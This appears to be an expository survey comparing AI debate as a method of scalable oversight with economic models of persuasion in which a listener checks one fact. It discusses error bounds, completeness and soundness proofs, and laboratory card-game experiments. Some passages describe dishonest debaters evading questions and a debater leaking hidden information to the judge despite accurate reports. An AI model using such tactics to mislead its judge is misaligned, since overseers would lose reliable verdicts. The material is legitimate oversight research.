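# Checking One Step of an AI Debate and Checking One Fact from a Speaker: Which Guarantees Carry Over

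## What is being compared, and what does one check reveal?

AI debate and the economics of persuasion both address how someone who can inspect very little can still decide correctly whether to accept a claim. AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue against each other, and a human judge picks the winner. The economics of persuasion, a branch of game theory, deals with a listener who must answer yes or no and an informed speaker who wants a yes. Both theories contain results in which the person deciding checks a single item. The listener checks a fact that held before the speaker said anything, whereas the judge checks a step that one of the debaters wrote.

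The problem arises when a claim rests on more material than its audience has time to check. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The finished paper depends on many small decisions, each with several plausible options, and the instructions omit some of the rules that matter, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge all of it. A shopper reading a smartphone's technical specifications faces a milder version of the same problem. Ball and Gao (2025), in *Checking Cheap Talk*, model a buyer who can inspect just one attribute of a product before deciding.

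### An employer and a judge

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) begins with a worker who tells an employer about two earlier jobs. The employer wants to hire the worker if average performance in the two jobs was above some minimum, but has time to interview only one of the two previous employers properly. The worker knows how both jobs went and wants to be hired regardless. The worker can claim anything, and the only hard evidence comes from the one interview. So the employer needs a rule for whom to call after hearing the worker's story and which answers justify hiring. The paper also gives a courtroom example with the same structure, in which a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other and the court can investigate only one of them. *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification* (Carroll and Egorov, 2019) adds a prosecutor who can corroborate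 only some of a defendant's statements and an insurer who can verify only part of a claim.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems see a question, state their answers, and take turns making short statements until a human judge decides which of them won. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) applies the idea to a long legal contract drafted by a language model. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but paying experts to read the entire contract for each round of training would be far too expensive. In the paper's simplest protocol, one debater writes out the whole argument, the other points to one alleged mistake, and the judge checks only that place, reading just the earlier lines on which it depends. (In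 other protocols, the debaters reach the disputed step by a back-and-forth search.) The judge therefore has a second expert, who wants the first one to lose, to choose what to check, while the employer has only the worker, who wants the job, to say which referee to call.

### A ledger with eight receipts

A treasurer claims that a club spent at least 100. A box holds the club's eight receipts, for 12, 7, 15, 9, 20, 11, 8 and 14. Adding them one at a time gives running totals of 12, 19, 34, 43, 63, 74, 82 and 96, so the claim is false. Anyone can add eight numbers, so the example represents the real problem only if we imagine a ledger of eight million lines and a person who has time to check one of them.

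The treasurer can lie in two ways. One is to misreport a receipt, reading out 25 when the fifth receipt shows 20, and then add correctly. The other is to read out every receipt correctly but write 68 for the fifth total, when 43 plus 20 is 63, and add correctly from there.

| Line | True receipt | True total | Receipt reported, false-receipt lie | Receipt reported, false-total lie | Total reported, either lie |
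|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 7 | 19 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| 3 | 15 | 34 | 15 | 15 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 43 | 9 | 9 | 43 |
| 5 | 20 | 63 | 25 | 20 | 68 |
| 6 | 11 | 74 | 11 | 11 | 79 |
| 7 | 8 | 82 | 8 | 8 | 87 |
| 8 | 14 | 96 | 14 | 14 | 101 |

Both lies produce the same column of totals, and both end at 101. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell them apart.

The amount on a receipt is a **fact**, meaning a feature of the world that exists before anyone speaks and whose true value a check reveals. Glazer and Rubinstein call it an aspect, and they call the full list of values the speaker's type, so the treasurer's type is the list of eight true amounts. Looking up the fifth receipt shows 20 and leaves the other seven as uncertain as before, except for what the treasurer's words suggest about them. Carroll and Egorov distinguish asking what the value is from the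 weaker check of asking whether it equals a particular number. If a bank clerk is asked whether the fifth receipt shows 25 and answers no, the listener learns that the treasurer lied but not what the club paid.

Each running total is a **step**, one line of an argument or computation that a debater produces from earlier lines. The **transcript** is the full list of steps that, according to the debater, lead to the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define it as a string with one entry for each moment of a computation of length *T*, where entry *t* is what the computation writes at moment *t* and the last entry is its output. They write *I*(*t*) for the set of earlier entries that the computation reads to produce entry *t*. In the ledger, if we count the receipts as things the computation can read, *I*(5) consists of the fourth total and the fifth receipt. For a language model, the transcript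 is the text it outputs, token by token (a token is a word or part of one).

A **local check** tests whether one step follows from the inputs claimed for it. In the false-total lie, the judge rejects line five because 43 and 20 make 63, not the stated 68. Line six passes because 68 and 11 do make 79, even though the true sixth total is 74. In the false-receipt lie, line five passes because 43 and 25 make 68. A local check therefore misses the misreported receipt, which the judge could find by looking in the box. Checking the fifth receipt in the box would not reveal the bad addition in the false-total lie, because the treasurer reported that receipt truthfully.

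Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out the false-receipt lie by assuming that all parties have access to the input. In the ledger, this means that both debaters and the judge can consult the box. Irving and colleagues explicitly state the same requirement for questions too big to show a human in full, such as an enormous photograph. When the debaters reveal small regions of it, neither must be able to lie about what a revealed region contains. They illustrate this with a coin toss, which two parties cannot usefully debate if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

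### What counts as deciding well

The persuasion models score a listener by **error probability**, the chance that the listener accepts a false claim or rejects a true one. Glazer and Rubinstein compute it on the assumption that each speaker says whatever makes acceptance most likely. Suppose the treasurer reads out all eight receipts, and the listener then draws one from the box at random and accepts if the amounts read out total at least 100 and the drawn receipt matches. A treasurer whose receipts total 96 needs to misreport only one of them. The listener fails to draw that receipt seven times in eight, so the error probability for her type is 7/8. For a treasurer whose receipts do total at least 100, it is zero. If half of all treasurers who make the claim are truthful, and each of the rest needs only one false receipt, the overall error probability is 7/16, hardly better than tossing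 a coin. Much of the theory is about how far a better rule can reduce such errors.

Debate theory uses two guarantees. **Completeness** means that if a claim is true, a debater who defends it honestly will get the judge to accept it with high probability, whatever the opponent does. **Soundness** means that if a claim is false, an honest opponent will get the judge to reject it with high probability, whatever its defender does. Completeness applies to the claim that the club spent at least 90, which is true. The treasurer writes out the correct totals, and no line the opponent points to will fail a local check. Soundness applies to the claim that the club spent at least 100, which is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues attach numbers to these guarantees. The judge must accept a true claim with probability at least *c*, which is above one half, and a false claim with probability at most *s*,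 which is below one half. If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, their protocols achieve *c* = 1 and *s* = 0. If the answer can vary each time the question is asked, they prove *c* = 3/5 and *s* = 2/5 under an extra condition that limits how much small shifts in judgement can change the final answer. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict then widens the gap between the two probabilities.

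A listener's error probability is an average weighted by how often each type of speaker appears, so it can be low even if the listener is always wrong about some rare type. Completeness and soundness, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues define them, hold for every claim separately and require no estimate of how common liars are. However, Li and colleagues point out that an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, was sound only on average over a distribution of questions, and they present a new protocol that is sound for each question.

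The score concerns only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win with acceptably accurate reports and still choose among them to tell the judge something about an unrelated matter. A small leak in each round can add up over a long debate, and a proof of soundness does not rule this out.

### Games, equilibria and promises

The debaters play a **zero-sum game**, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) writes this as *u*₂ = −*u*₁, where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the debaters' payoffs. In the version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts, and the other's is one minus that probability. These payoffs sum to one instead of zero, but the incentives are the same. Debaters who take opposite sides always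 have opposed interests, whereas a speaker and a listener have them only when the speaker's claim is false. If the receipts come to 104, for example, the treasurer and the listener both want the listener to accept the claim.

An **equilibrium** is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. If the listener always looks up the first receipt, a lying treasurer will put her lie somewhere else, and the listener would then do better to check elsewhere too, so those strategies are not an equilibrium. If the listener picks a receipt at random and the lie is equally likely to be on any line, neither gains by changing strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that in every equilibrium of the debate game both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They base this hope on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and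 they acknowledge that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

Some equilibria also give stronger guarantees than others. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, honest play is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a debater whatever the other one does. Prover-estimator debate guaranteed soundness only at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, but the reply may depend on that strategy in a complicated way. Li and colleagues argue that a dominant-strategy equilibrium is much easier to reach by training. That seems plausible, since a debater can then learn one way of playing instead of a different answer to every way of cheating.

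**Commitment** means that the listener or judge is bound in advance to a decision rule. Suppose that nine in ten claims like the treasurer's are false, each resting on one misreported receipt, and that the listener has promised to accept if one randomly drawn receipt matches. A match raises the chance that the claim is true from 10 per cent to only about 11. A listener free to reconsider would refuse, and a treasurer who foresaw this would not believe the promise. Glazer and Rubinstein assume a committed listener, then show that in their model with two facts the listener's best rule is one he would be willing to follow even without commitment. Ball and Gao assume no commitment, so their buyer does whatever looks best after the check. In Carroll and Egorov's model, the receiver is bound to a way of choosing what to verify but has no control over what happens afterwards. Debate protocols include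 commitment by definition, because they fix what the judge checks and which debater wins after each possible result, so a judge who finds the disputed line correct cannot rule differently because of doubts about the rest of the contract.

### Why compare them

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that, for certain trios of speakers, a listener who checks one fact must make errors whose probabilities sum to at least one, whatever rule the listener uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who checks one step can avoid all errors if human judgement is consistent and the debater who is right plays well. Both results are theorems, so the apparent conflict must come from their different assumptions.

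The two models assume different things about who knows what. In the persuasion model, only the speaker knows the facts. The listener knows how likely each combination of facts is and can check one fact. In the debate model, both debaters can carry out the whole computation and predict what a human would say about any step of it. The judge doesn't need a prior estimate of how likely the claim is to be true. The debate model therefore makes two changes to the persuasion model. It adds a second informed party, and it has the judge check a step instead of a fact. Either change might be what removes the error.

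Some existing work makes only one of the two changes. In the "feature debate" of Kovařík and Carey, two informed debaters reveal features of the world, and the judge can verify at most one feature in each debate. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have coincided with higher or lower productivity. He has no time to study every precedent, so he asks two economists with opposite biases for four supporting examples each, and announces beforehand how he will choose between them. Both models have two informed parties, as in AI debate, but the parties argue with facts, as in the persuasion models.

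The distinction matters in practice because an AI system's report usually contains both facts and steps. In the social-science project of Li and colleagues, a respondent's survey answer is a fact, and the regression computed from the answers is a step. A supervisor applies a theorem outside its assumptions if they trust a guarantee proved for steps when the dispute is over the survey data, or give up on checking a regression because of a limit proved for facts.

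## How well can a listener decide by checking one fact from one speaker?

A listener who can check only one fact, with only the speaker to help him choose it, usually can't avoid making some mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein work out how few he can make. They mostly consider the case of two facts, where a speaker's type is a pair of values, (*x*₁, *x*₂). The listener wants to accept exactly those speakers whose pairs are in the acceptable set, *A*.

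Before the speaker talks, the listener announces a rule. The rule lists the messages she may send. For each message it fixes how likely he is to decide without checking, to check the first fact or to check the second, and which values will then lead him to accept. The speaker knows the rule and replies in whatever way suits her best, and the best rule is the one with the lowest weighted average of errors. (If hiring a bad worker costs more than losing a good one, he can multiply the weights by the costs, and the results stay the same.)

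The listener cannot fine a speaker for lying; he can only reject her. An unacceptable speaker would be rejected if she told the truth, so she loses nothing by lying, even if she is caught.

### The two referees

Suppose the employer wants only workers who did well in both earlier jobs, and has time to call only one referee. Consider three types of worker: good in both jobs, good in the first only, and good in the second only. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under any rule, the employer's error probabilities for these three types sum to at least one. They call this the **L-principle** because the three types form an L on a grid with one job along each side.

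To see why, take any rule and let *m* be the message that works best for the worker who did well in both jobs. After *m*, with probability *a*₀ the employer hires without calling anyone, and with probability *r*₀ he rejects without calling anyone. With probability *a*₁ he calls the first referee and will hire if the report is good, and with probability *r*₁ he calls the first referee and will reject even if the report is good. Define *a*₂ and *r*₂ in the same way for the second referee. The six probabilities sum to one.

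1. The employer wrongly rejects the worker who did well in both jobs with probability *r*₀ + *r*₁ + *r*₂.
2. The worker who did well only in the first job can send *m* too. She gets the job if the employer calls nobody and accepts, or if he calls the first referee and hires on a good report. His error probability for her is therefore at least *a*₀ + *a*₁. It may be higher, since some other message may suit her better.
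3. By the same reasoning, his error probability for the worker who did well only in the second job is at least *a*₀ + *a*₂.
4. The three errors together come to at least *r*₀ + *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *a*₀ + *a*₁ + *a*₀ + *a*₂, which is 1 + *a*₀, and so at least one.

The proof doesn't depend on the content of *m*. The bound is the same whether the employer asks for a single word or a ten-page essay, because the other two workers can say anything the best worker can say. The employer can tell them apart only by making the phone call, and one call distinguishes the best worker from only one of the other two.

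| Employer's rule | Error: good in both | Error: good in first only | Error: good in second only | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Call the first referee, hire on a good report | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Call the second referee, hire on a good report | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin to pick the referee, hire on a good report | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Hire everyone | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

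If these three types and the worker who did badly in both jobs are all equally common, the employer must err at least a quarter of the time, and each of the first four rules achieves that minimum. If they are not equally common, he should use a rule that errs only on the rarest of the three. Suppose half of all workers did well in both jobs, a fifth only in the first, a tenth only in the second, and a fifth in neither. The employer should then call the second referee and hire if the report is good. He wrongly hires the one worker in ten who did well only in the second job. No rule can have a lower average error, because his error probabilities for the three types must sum to at least one.

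With more than two facts, the same bound holds for an acceptable type and two unacceptable types that each differ from it in exactly one fact.

### When two values must sum to one

In the two-referee case, the employer does just as well without listening to the speaker. Glazer and Rubinstein's next example shows how much a speaker can help. Each of the two facts now has a value between 0 and 1, all pairs of values are equally likely, and the listener wants to accept when the values sum to at least 1.

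If the listener ignores what the speaker says, he can do no better than check one value and accept if it is at least 1/2. He errs a quarter of the time, because one time in eight the value he checks is high enough but the sum is too low, and one time in eight the reverse happens. Asking the speaker to state both values and checking one at random doesn't help. Half of all speakers are unacceptable, and each needs to misstate only one value, which the check misses half the time, so the listener still errs a quarter of the time.

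Suppose instead that the listener tells the speaker to point to a value of at least *z*, checks that value, and accepts if it is at least *z*. For *z* of 1/2 or more, he wrongly rejects speakers whose values are both below *z* but sum to at least 1. On a unit square of all possible pairs of values, these speakers fill a triangle with two sides of length 2*z* − 1 and an area of (2*z* − 1)²/2. He also wrongly accepts speakers who have one value of at least *z* but whose values sum to less than 1. These speakers fill two triangles with a combined area of (1 − *z*)². The total area is smallest at *z* = 2/3, where each of the three triangles has an area of 1/18 and the error probability is 1/6.

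The L-principle shows that no rule of any kind can do better. In the triangle of wrongly rejected speakers, both values are at most 2/3 and sum to at least 1. Lowering either value by 1/3 brings the sum to 1 or less, so the new point is unacceptable (apart from a single corner, which has no area). The original point and the two new ones form an L, so under any rule their errors sum to at least one. Doing this for every point in the triangle covers that triangle and two shifted copies of it, so the total error over all three is at least the area of one triangle, 1/18. Glazer and Rubinstein build two more families of Ls in the same way from the triangles of wrongly accepted speakers. The nine triangles don't overlap, so the total error is at least 3/18, or 1/6.

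### Choosing the fact at random

The listener in that example does not randomize, but he should when a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other. Suppose each witness described a getaway car as red, blue or green, all nine combinations are equally likely, and the court wants to release the suspect only if the two colours differ. One testimony by itself does not help the court decide, because whatever colour the first witness gave, the chance that the second gave a different one is two in three.

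The court can ask the lawyer to report both testimonies, toss a coin to decide which witness to investigate, and release the suspect if that witness confirms the report. A lawyer whose witnesses disagree always succeeds, while one whose witnesses agree must misreport one of them and is caught half the time. The witnesses agree in three of the nine combinations, so the court makes an average of one and a half errors across the nine, an error probability of 1/6.

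Without the coin, the lawyer knows which witness the court will investigate, so she tells the truth about that one and makes up what the other said. The court's best rule is to name a colour in advance, say red, and release the suspect if the lawyer can produce a witness who said something else. It then errs when both said blue and when both said green, two combinations in nine. The L-principle rules out anything better. Suppose the court correctly keeps the suspect when both witnesses said red. If it also keeps him when both said blue, it must wrongly keep him when one said red and the other blue, because those three combinations form an L and a rule without randomness errs on each combination either always or never. Blue therefore adds at least one error, and so does green, which makes at least two. With *I* colours instead of three, the court makes *I*/2 errors with the coin and *I* −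 1 without it, out of *I*² combinations.

*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) describes the listener's random choice of which fact to check as a verification device. The speaker has to get both facts right because she doesn't know which one he will check, so he learns more than the one fact he checks. He loses this benefit if she can predict his choice.

Randomness does not always help, though. If the lawyer had to show that the testimonies match, and there were three colours, the court could do no better than keep every suspect, which gives an error probability of 1/3. Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that the listener needs no randomness when all pairs of values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a higher value always counts in the speaker's favour, and the unacceptable pairs form a convex region (one that contains the whole straight line between any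 two of its points). The example with the sum meets these conditions. Adding a third fact can change the result. If three facts each either support the speaker or don't, and the listener wants at least two in her favour, he should have her name two supporting facts and check one of them at random. His error probability is then 3/16, compared with 1/4 for the best rule without randomness.

### Computing the best rule

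For any finite list of types, the listener can find the best rule by solving a linear programme, which means minimising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. The unknowns are the error probabilities, one for each type, and the sum to minimise is the average error. The constraints are that the three errors in every L sum to at least one and that no error is negative.

Every possible rule satisfies these constraints, so no rule can do better than the solution. Glazer and Rubinstein then show how to build a rule that does equally well. Here κ (kappa) is a type's error probability in the solution. When a speaker claims the acceptable type (*i*, *j*), the listener rejects her outright with probability equal to that type's κ. He checks her first fact with a probability no higher than the smallest κ among the unacceptable types whose first value is *i*, and her second fact with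 a probability no higher than the smallest κ among those whose second value is *j*. The constraints guarantee that these three probabilities can sum to one. He accepts if the fact he checks matches her claim. An unacceptable speaker whose first value really is *i* can claim to be (*i*, *j*), but she is accepted only if he checks the first fact, which happens with a probability no greater than her own κ. So no type's error probability exceeds its κ.

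Under this rule, the listener only checks whether a claimed value is correct. Learning the actual value after a failed check would not help him. So with two facts, the best achievable error is the same for both kinds of check that Carroll and Egorov distinguish, those that reveal the actual value and those that reveal only whether the claim is correct.

The probabilities are also simple. Glazer and Rubinstein conjectured that the programme's solutions would contain no fractions other than 1/2, and that 1/2 would occur only for unacceptable types. The mathematician Noga Alon proved the first part and refuted the second, so the listener needs only one fair coin. After an acceptable claim, he rejects outright, checks one particular fact, tosses the coin to choose between the two facts, or tosses it to choose between rejecting and checking one particular fact. The last option is sometimes unavoidable.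 Glazer and Rubinstein construct an eight-by-seven grid of types on which every best rule rejects some acceptable speaker half the time.

With two facts, the best rule errs at most a third of the time, for any acceptable set and any distribution of types. Let δ be the probability that the speaker is acceptable. Rejecting everyone gives an error of δ. Asking for both values and checking one at random gives an error of at most (1 − δ)/2, because an unacceptable speaker must misstate at least one value to be accepted, and the check misses the lie at most half the time. The listener can pick the better of these two rules, so the error is at most the smaller of the two numbers, which is largest when δ is 1/3 and both equal 1/3. The error reaches 1/3 in the example of the court that must decide whether two testimonies match, with three colours. A listener who could check nothing would err half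 the time in the worst case, so checking one of the two facts lowers the worst-case error from 1/2 to 1/3.

### Would the listener keep his word?

All of this assumes that the listener commits to a rule, but the best rules that Glazer and Rubinstein construct would still work without that commitment. They are **credible**, meaning that the speaker has an optimal strategy that gives the listener no reason to depart from the rule at any stage.

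In the two-referee example with all four types equally common, everyone who did well in at least one job claims to have done well in both. An employer who hears that claim gives each of the three types that make it a probability of 1/3. He errs with probability 1/3 whether he rejects at once or calls either referee and hires on a good report. He would neither gain nor lose by departing from any of the first four rules in the table. For more complicated cases, Glazer and Rubinstein derive the speaker's behaviour from the dual, a second linear programme paired with the first that has the same optimal value. The dual attaches a weight to each L, and these weights determine how often each unacceptable type should make each false claim.

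This doesn't contradict the earlier treasurer example, in which nine in ten claims were false and the listener would not have kept his promise to accept after one matching receipt. That promise was a bad rule for such a dishonest group. Refusing every treasurer is wrong only one time in ten, and a listener will willingly follow that rule.

Glazer and Rubinstein don't put much weight on credibility as a test. A listener may keep his word for the sake of his reputation, and the kind of equilibrium they use, sequential equilibrium, lets him believe whatever he likes after a message that nobody was expected to send. A more practical difficulty is that a credible rule is only one equilibrium among many. *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2018) analyzes a card game with several equilibria. The speaker holds two cards, each equally likely to be anything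 from 1 to 9, and the listener wants to accept hands that sum to at least 11. In the best equilibrium for him, he accepts exactly the hands that contain a 7 or higher and decides correctly for 66 of the 81 possible hands. There is also a babbling equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the speaker's messages because they carry no information, and she has no reason to make them informative because he ignores them. He then accepts if the card he happens to check is at least 6, and decides correctly for 61 hands.

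The best equilibrium also requires speakers to lie in strange ways that real people seem unlikely to coordinate on. Suppose that everyone holding a 7 and a card too low to reach 11 claims to hold a 7 and a 4, the smallest lie that reaches 11. A listener who hears that claim and confirms the 7 then faces an honest speaker only one time in four, so he should reject the claim. For the equilibrium to hold, liars have to spread their lies over several claims. Some speakers also have to claim two sixes falsely even though the listener will reject them, because otherwise a claim of two sixes would prove a good hand and he should accept it.

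### When the speaker chooses what to show

In the 2006 paper, the speaker, not the listener, chooses which one of her available pieces of evidence to present, and the rule specifies which pieces will persuade him. One example has five independent facts, each equally likely to favour the speaker or not. The listener wants to accept if at least three favour her, but she can show him only two. If he accepts any two, he errs whenever exactly two favour her, which happens in 10 of the 32 cases. He can reduce his errors by adding an arbitrary restriction. Suppose the facts are the opinions of Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, and he insists on two women or two men. Any three supporters include two of the same sex, so he never rejects a speaker he should accept. He wrongly accepts in only four cases, and Glazer and Rubinstein use a wider version of the L-principle to show that four is the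 minimum.

The listener never needs to randomise in this model. Suppose a rule accepts some pieces of evidence with probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. The lowest of these probabilities is the best that some speakers can get. If at least half of those speakers (weighted by how common they are) are acceptable, the listener can raise that probability to the next level without adding to his errors; otherwise he can lower it to zero. Repeating this leaves only probabilities of 0 and 1.

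The listener also doesn't need to commit to a rule in advance. In every finite problem of this kind, every best rule is credible, meaning that he would still choose to follow it after seeing the speaker's fact. In the example with two values that must sum to at least 1, the speaker shows the higher of her two values. If the listener sees 0.6, he knows the other value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.6. The chance that it reaches the required 0.4 is one in three, so he rejects. The chance passes one half exactly when the value shown passes 2/3, which is the threshold of the best rule.

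A second example in the same paper concerns a television producer who wants a guest with firm views. A fifth of candidates are hawks, a fifth are doves, three in ten are pretenders who can talk like either, and three in ten can say nothing. If the producer judges each statement by its content alone, he rejects everyone, because a hawkish or dovish statement could come from a pretender, and pretenders outnumber either group. He is then wrong about the 40 per cent who are hawks or doves. Inviting anyone who makes either statement cuts the error to 30 per cent. This rule is credible if pretenders divide themselves evenly between the two statements, because each statement then comes from a genuine hawk or dove four times in seven. Glazer and Rubinstein call the even division a knife-edge condition, but with their numbers the rule is credible as long as between one third and two thirds of pretenders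 make each statement.

They also show that commitment can matter when the listener has three responses instead of two. In their example, the state is 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. The speaker can send only signal 1 in state 1, but can send either signal in state 2. The listener gains 1 if his action matches the state, loses 1 if he takes the action meant for the other state, and gets 0 from a third action. The speaker always likes action 1 best and the third action least. To get her to reveal state 2, the listener must threaten to answer signal 1 with the third action. But if the threat works, she sends signal 1 only in state 1, so when he sees that signal he would rather take action 1.

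Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, identifies the assumption that separates these cases. Commitment and randomness have no value if the listener's utility is a concave transformation of the speaker's. Roughly, as the speaker gets more of what she wants, the listener's benefit can grow more slowly or start to fall, but it cannot fall and then rise. This always holds with only two actions, since a straight line joins any two points. It fails in the three-action example because, in state 1, the listener's payoff falls from 0 to −1 and then rises to 1 as the action moves from the speaker's least favourite to her favourite.

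Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, puts Glazer and Rubinstein's two models into one framework and shows that they differ only in randomness. If the speaker can predict which evidence the listener will ask for, she can bring it with her, so he need not ask. Letting him ask for proof after she makes a claim therefore improves on a single presentation only when he gains by keeping his question unpredictable. Sher also shows that the L-principle does not capture every constraint once the available evidence is more complicated than one value from each of two facts. A listener who can ask for proof after hearing the claim still gains nothing from commitment.

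Random questions are unnecessary under a condition Sher calls **foresight**. It requires that in every acceptable case the speaker has one piece of evidence that is hardest to fake, meaning that any unacceptable speaker who could produce it could also produce the rest of the acceptable speaker's evidence. The lawyer with contradictory witnesses has no such evidence. If one witness said red and the other blue, a lawyer whose witnesses both said red could match the first testimony but not the second, and a lawyer whose witnesses both said blue could match the second but not the first. Neither testimony is hardest to fake, so the court needs to choose its question at random.

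### The card game in the laboratory

Burdea and colleagues had 192 students at the University of Nottingham play the card game described above. Each student kept the role of speaker or listener for all 30 rounds, with changing partners. The speaker saw both cards and made a true or false claim about each. In half of the sessions the listener then chose one card to look at, as in the 2004 model, and in the other half the speaker chose which card to reveal, as in the 2006 model. Listeners could not commit to a rule in either version. The listener earned a point, worth 50 pence, for a correct decision, and the speaker earned one whenever the listener accepted.

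For the 1,440 hands dealt in each version, the best equilibrium predicts an error rate of 18.7 per cent. Listeners erred 21.8 per cent of the time when they chose the card and 23.3 per cent when the speaker chose it. Only the second gap from the prediction was statistically significant. The lack of a significant gap in the first version is weak evidence that its listeners reached the predicted payoff, because each version had only eight independent groups of players, and some of the groups in which the listener chose did better than predicted while others did worse.

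In the sessions where the speaker chose which card to reveal, speakers behaved largely as the theory predicts. When they claimed a good hand, they revealed the higher card 96 per cent of the time. Listeners made most of the mistakes. They should have accepted a 7 and rejected a 6, but they accepted the 6 more than 40 per cent of the time and rejected the 7 about a third of the time. In the sessions where listeners chose, they checked the higher of the two claims only 65 per cent of the time, and none did so in every round. They nearly always rejected when the card contradicted the claim, but they were too ready to accept when it matched, even if the card was low.

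A revised version of *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2020) calculates how well other ways of deciding would have worked on the claims that speakers actually made when the listener chose the card.

| Listener's way of deciding | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Reject every hand | 43.8% |
| Ignore the claims, check a card at random, accept a 6 or higher | 24.8% |
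| What the listeners actually did | 21.8% |
| Check a card at random, accept if it matches a claim to a good hand | 20.8% |
| Check the higher claim, accept a 7 or higher | 18.3% |
| Check the higher claim, accept a 7 or higher that matches a claim to a good hand | 15.2% |
| Best reply to each separate claim | 14.7% |

Real listeners gained only three percentage points over a person who paid no attention to what the speaker said. The rule one line from the bottom is one of Glazer and Rubinstein's best rules, and it would have cut the errors by almost a third. It would even have beaten the theoretical prediction of 18.7 per cent, because real speakers were more honest than the model assumes. About a fifth of those with bad hands reported them truthfully, and of 198 hands that speakers described as bad, only one was good. Two other best rules, which do equally well against perfectly calculating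 speakers, can differ in practice for the same reason. Checking the higher claim and accepting any 7 is also optimal in theory, but it throws away the confessions. (The best reply in the last line looks slightly better than it should, since Burdea and colleagues derived it from the same hands on which they scored it.)

Speakers with a bad hand that contained a 7 or higher won acceptance 68 per cent of the time when they chose the card to be checked and 44 per cent when the listener chose it. Speakers with a bad hand that contained no such card did better when the listener chose, winning acceptance 23 per cent of the time rather than 14. These effects roughly cancelled out, and listeners' overall error rates did not differ significantly between the two versions. Further sessions, in which a sum of 9 was enough for a good hand, followed the same pattern. The predicted error rate was 10.9 per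 cent, and listeners erred 12.8 per cent of the time when they chose the card and 17.0 per cent when the speaker did. Again, the error rate was significantly higher than predicted only when the speaker chose.

The published version, *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023), adds sessions in which the listener sees no card, and brings the number of participants to 540. Some speakers with bad hands admitted it there too, so listeners could have done better than the equilibrium prediction, but their own mistakes kept them close to it. Listeners who saw one card earned significantly more than those who saw none, whether the listener or the speaker chose the card.

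## How does AI debate narrow a long argument to one disputed step?

Unlike the listener in a persuasion model, the judge in an AI debate can take advice on what to check from an opponent who wants the claim to fail. The rules of the debate must let this opponent lead the judge to the mistake and stop the other debater from drawing the judge away from it.

### The debate game

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, the debaters make up to a fixed number of statements, and the judge awards the win to the debater who gave the most useful true information. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a false one.

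"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them gives up because they no longer expect to change the judge's mind. It shouldn't end as soon as the judge feels sure, because the judge might have felt sure of Bali before hearing about the passport, and of Alaska before hearing about the expedited service.

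All the points and counterpoints about the holiday would form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it. Following one path keeps the debate short, but it works only if a debater who abandons a line of argument loses. If Alice had responded to Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob should have won, because he had already shown that Alaska was not the best answer. Refuting one point must also be enough to win, however many other points the opponent made. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that human judges may find this odd, and may still believe a debater who made one misleading point and one convincing one.

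AI debate relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and whether this is true seems to depend a good deal on the rules. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people played the debaters. They debated questions from a book of physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. In free-form debates, the dishonest debater could often pretend not to understand a question or answer it with another question, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a case were unreliable. The researchers therefore wrote rules that force the debate to narrow. In each round, both sides support their positions with a few short claims and object to the other side's claims. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round,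 and the winner of the last round wins the whole debate.

### What perfect debaters could settle

To study what such a game could achieve in principle, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer only fairly easy questions. If a debater gives it a proposed solution, it can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. With a second debater, it can settle questions of the form "is there a move for Alice that wins whatever Bob replies?", and each extra turn allows questions with one more "is there" or "whatever".

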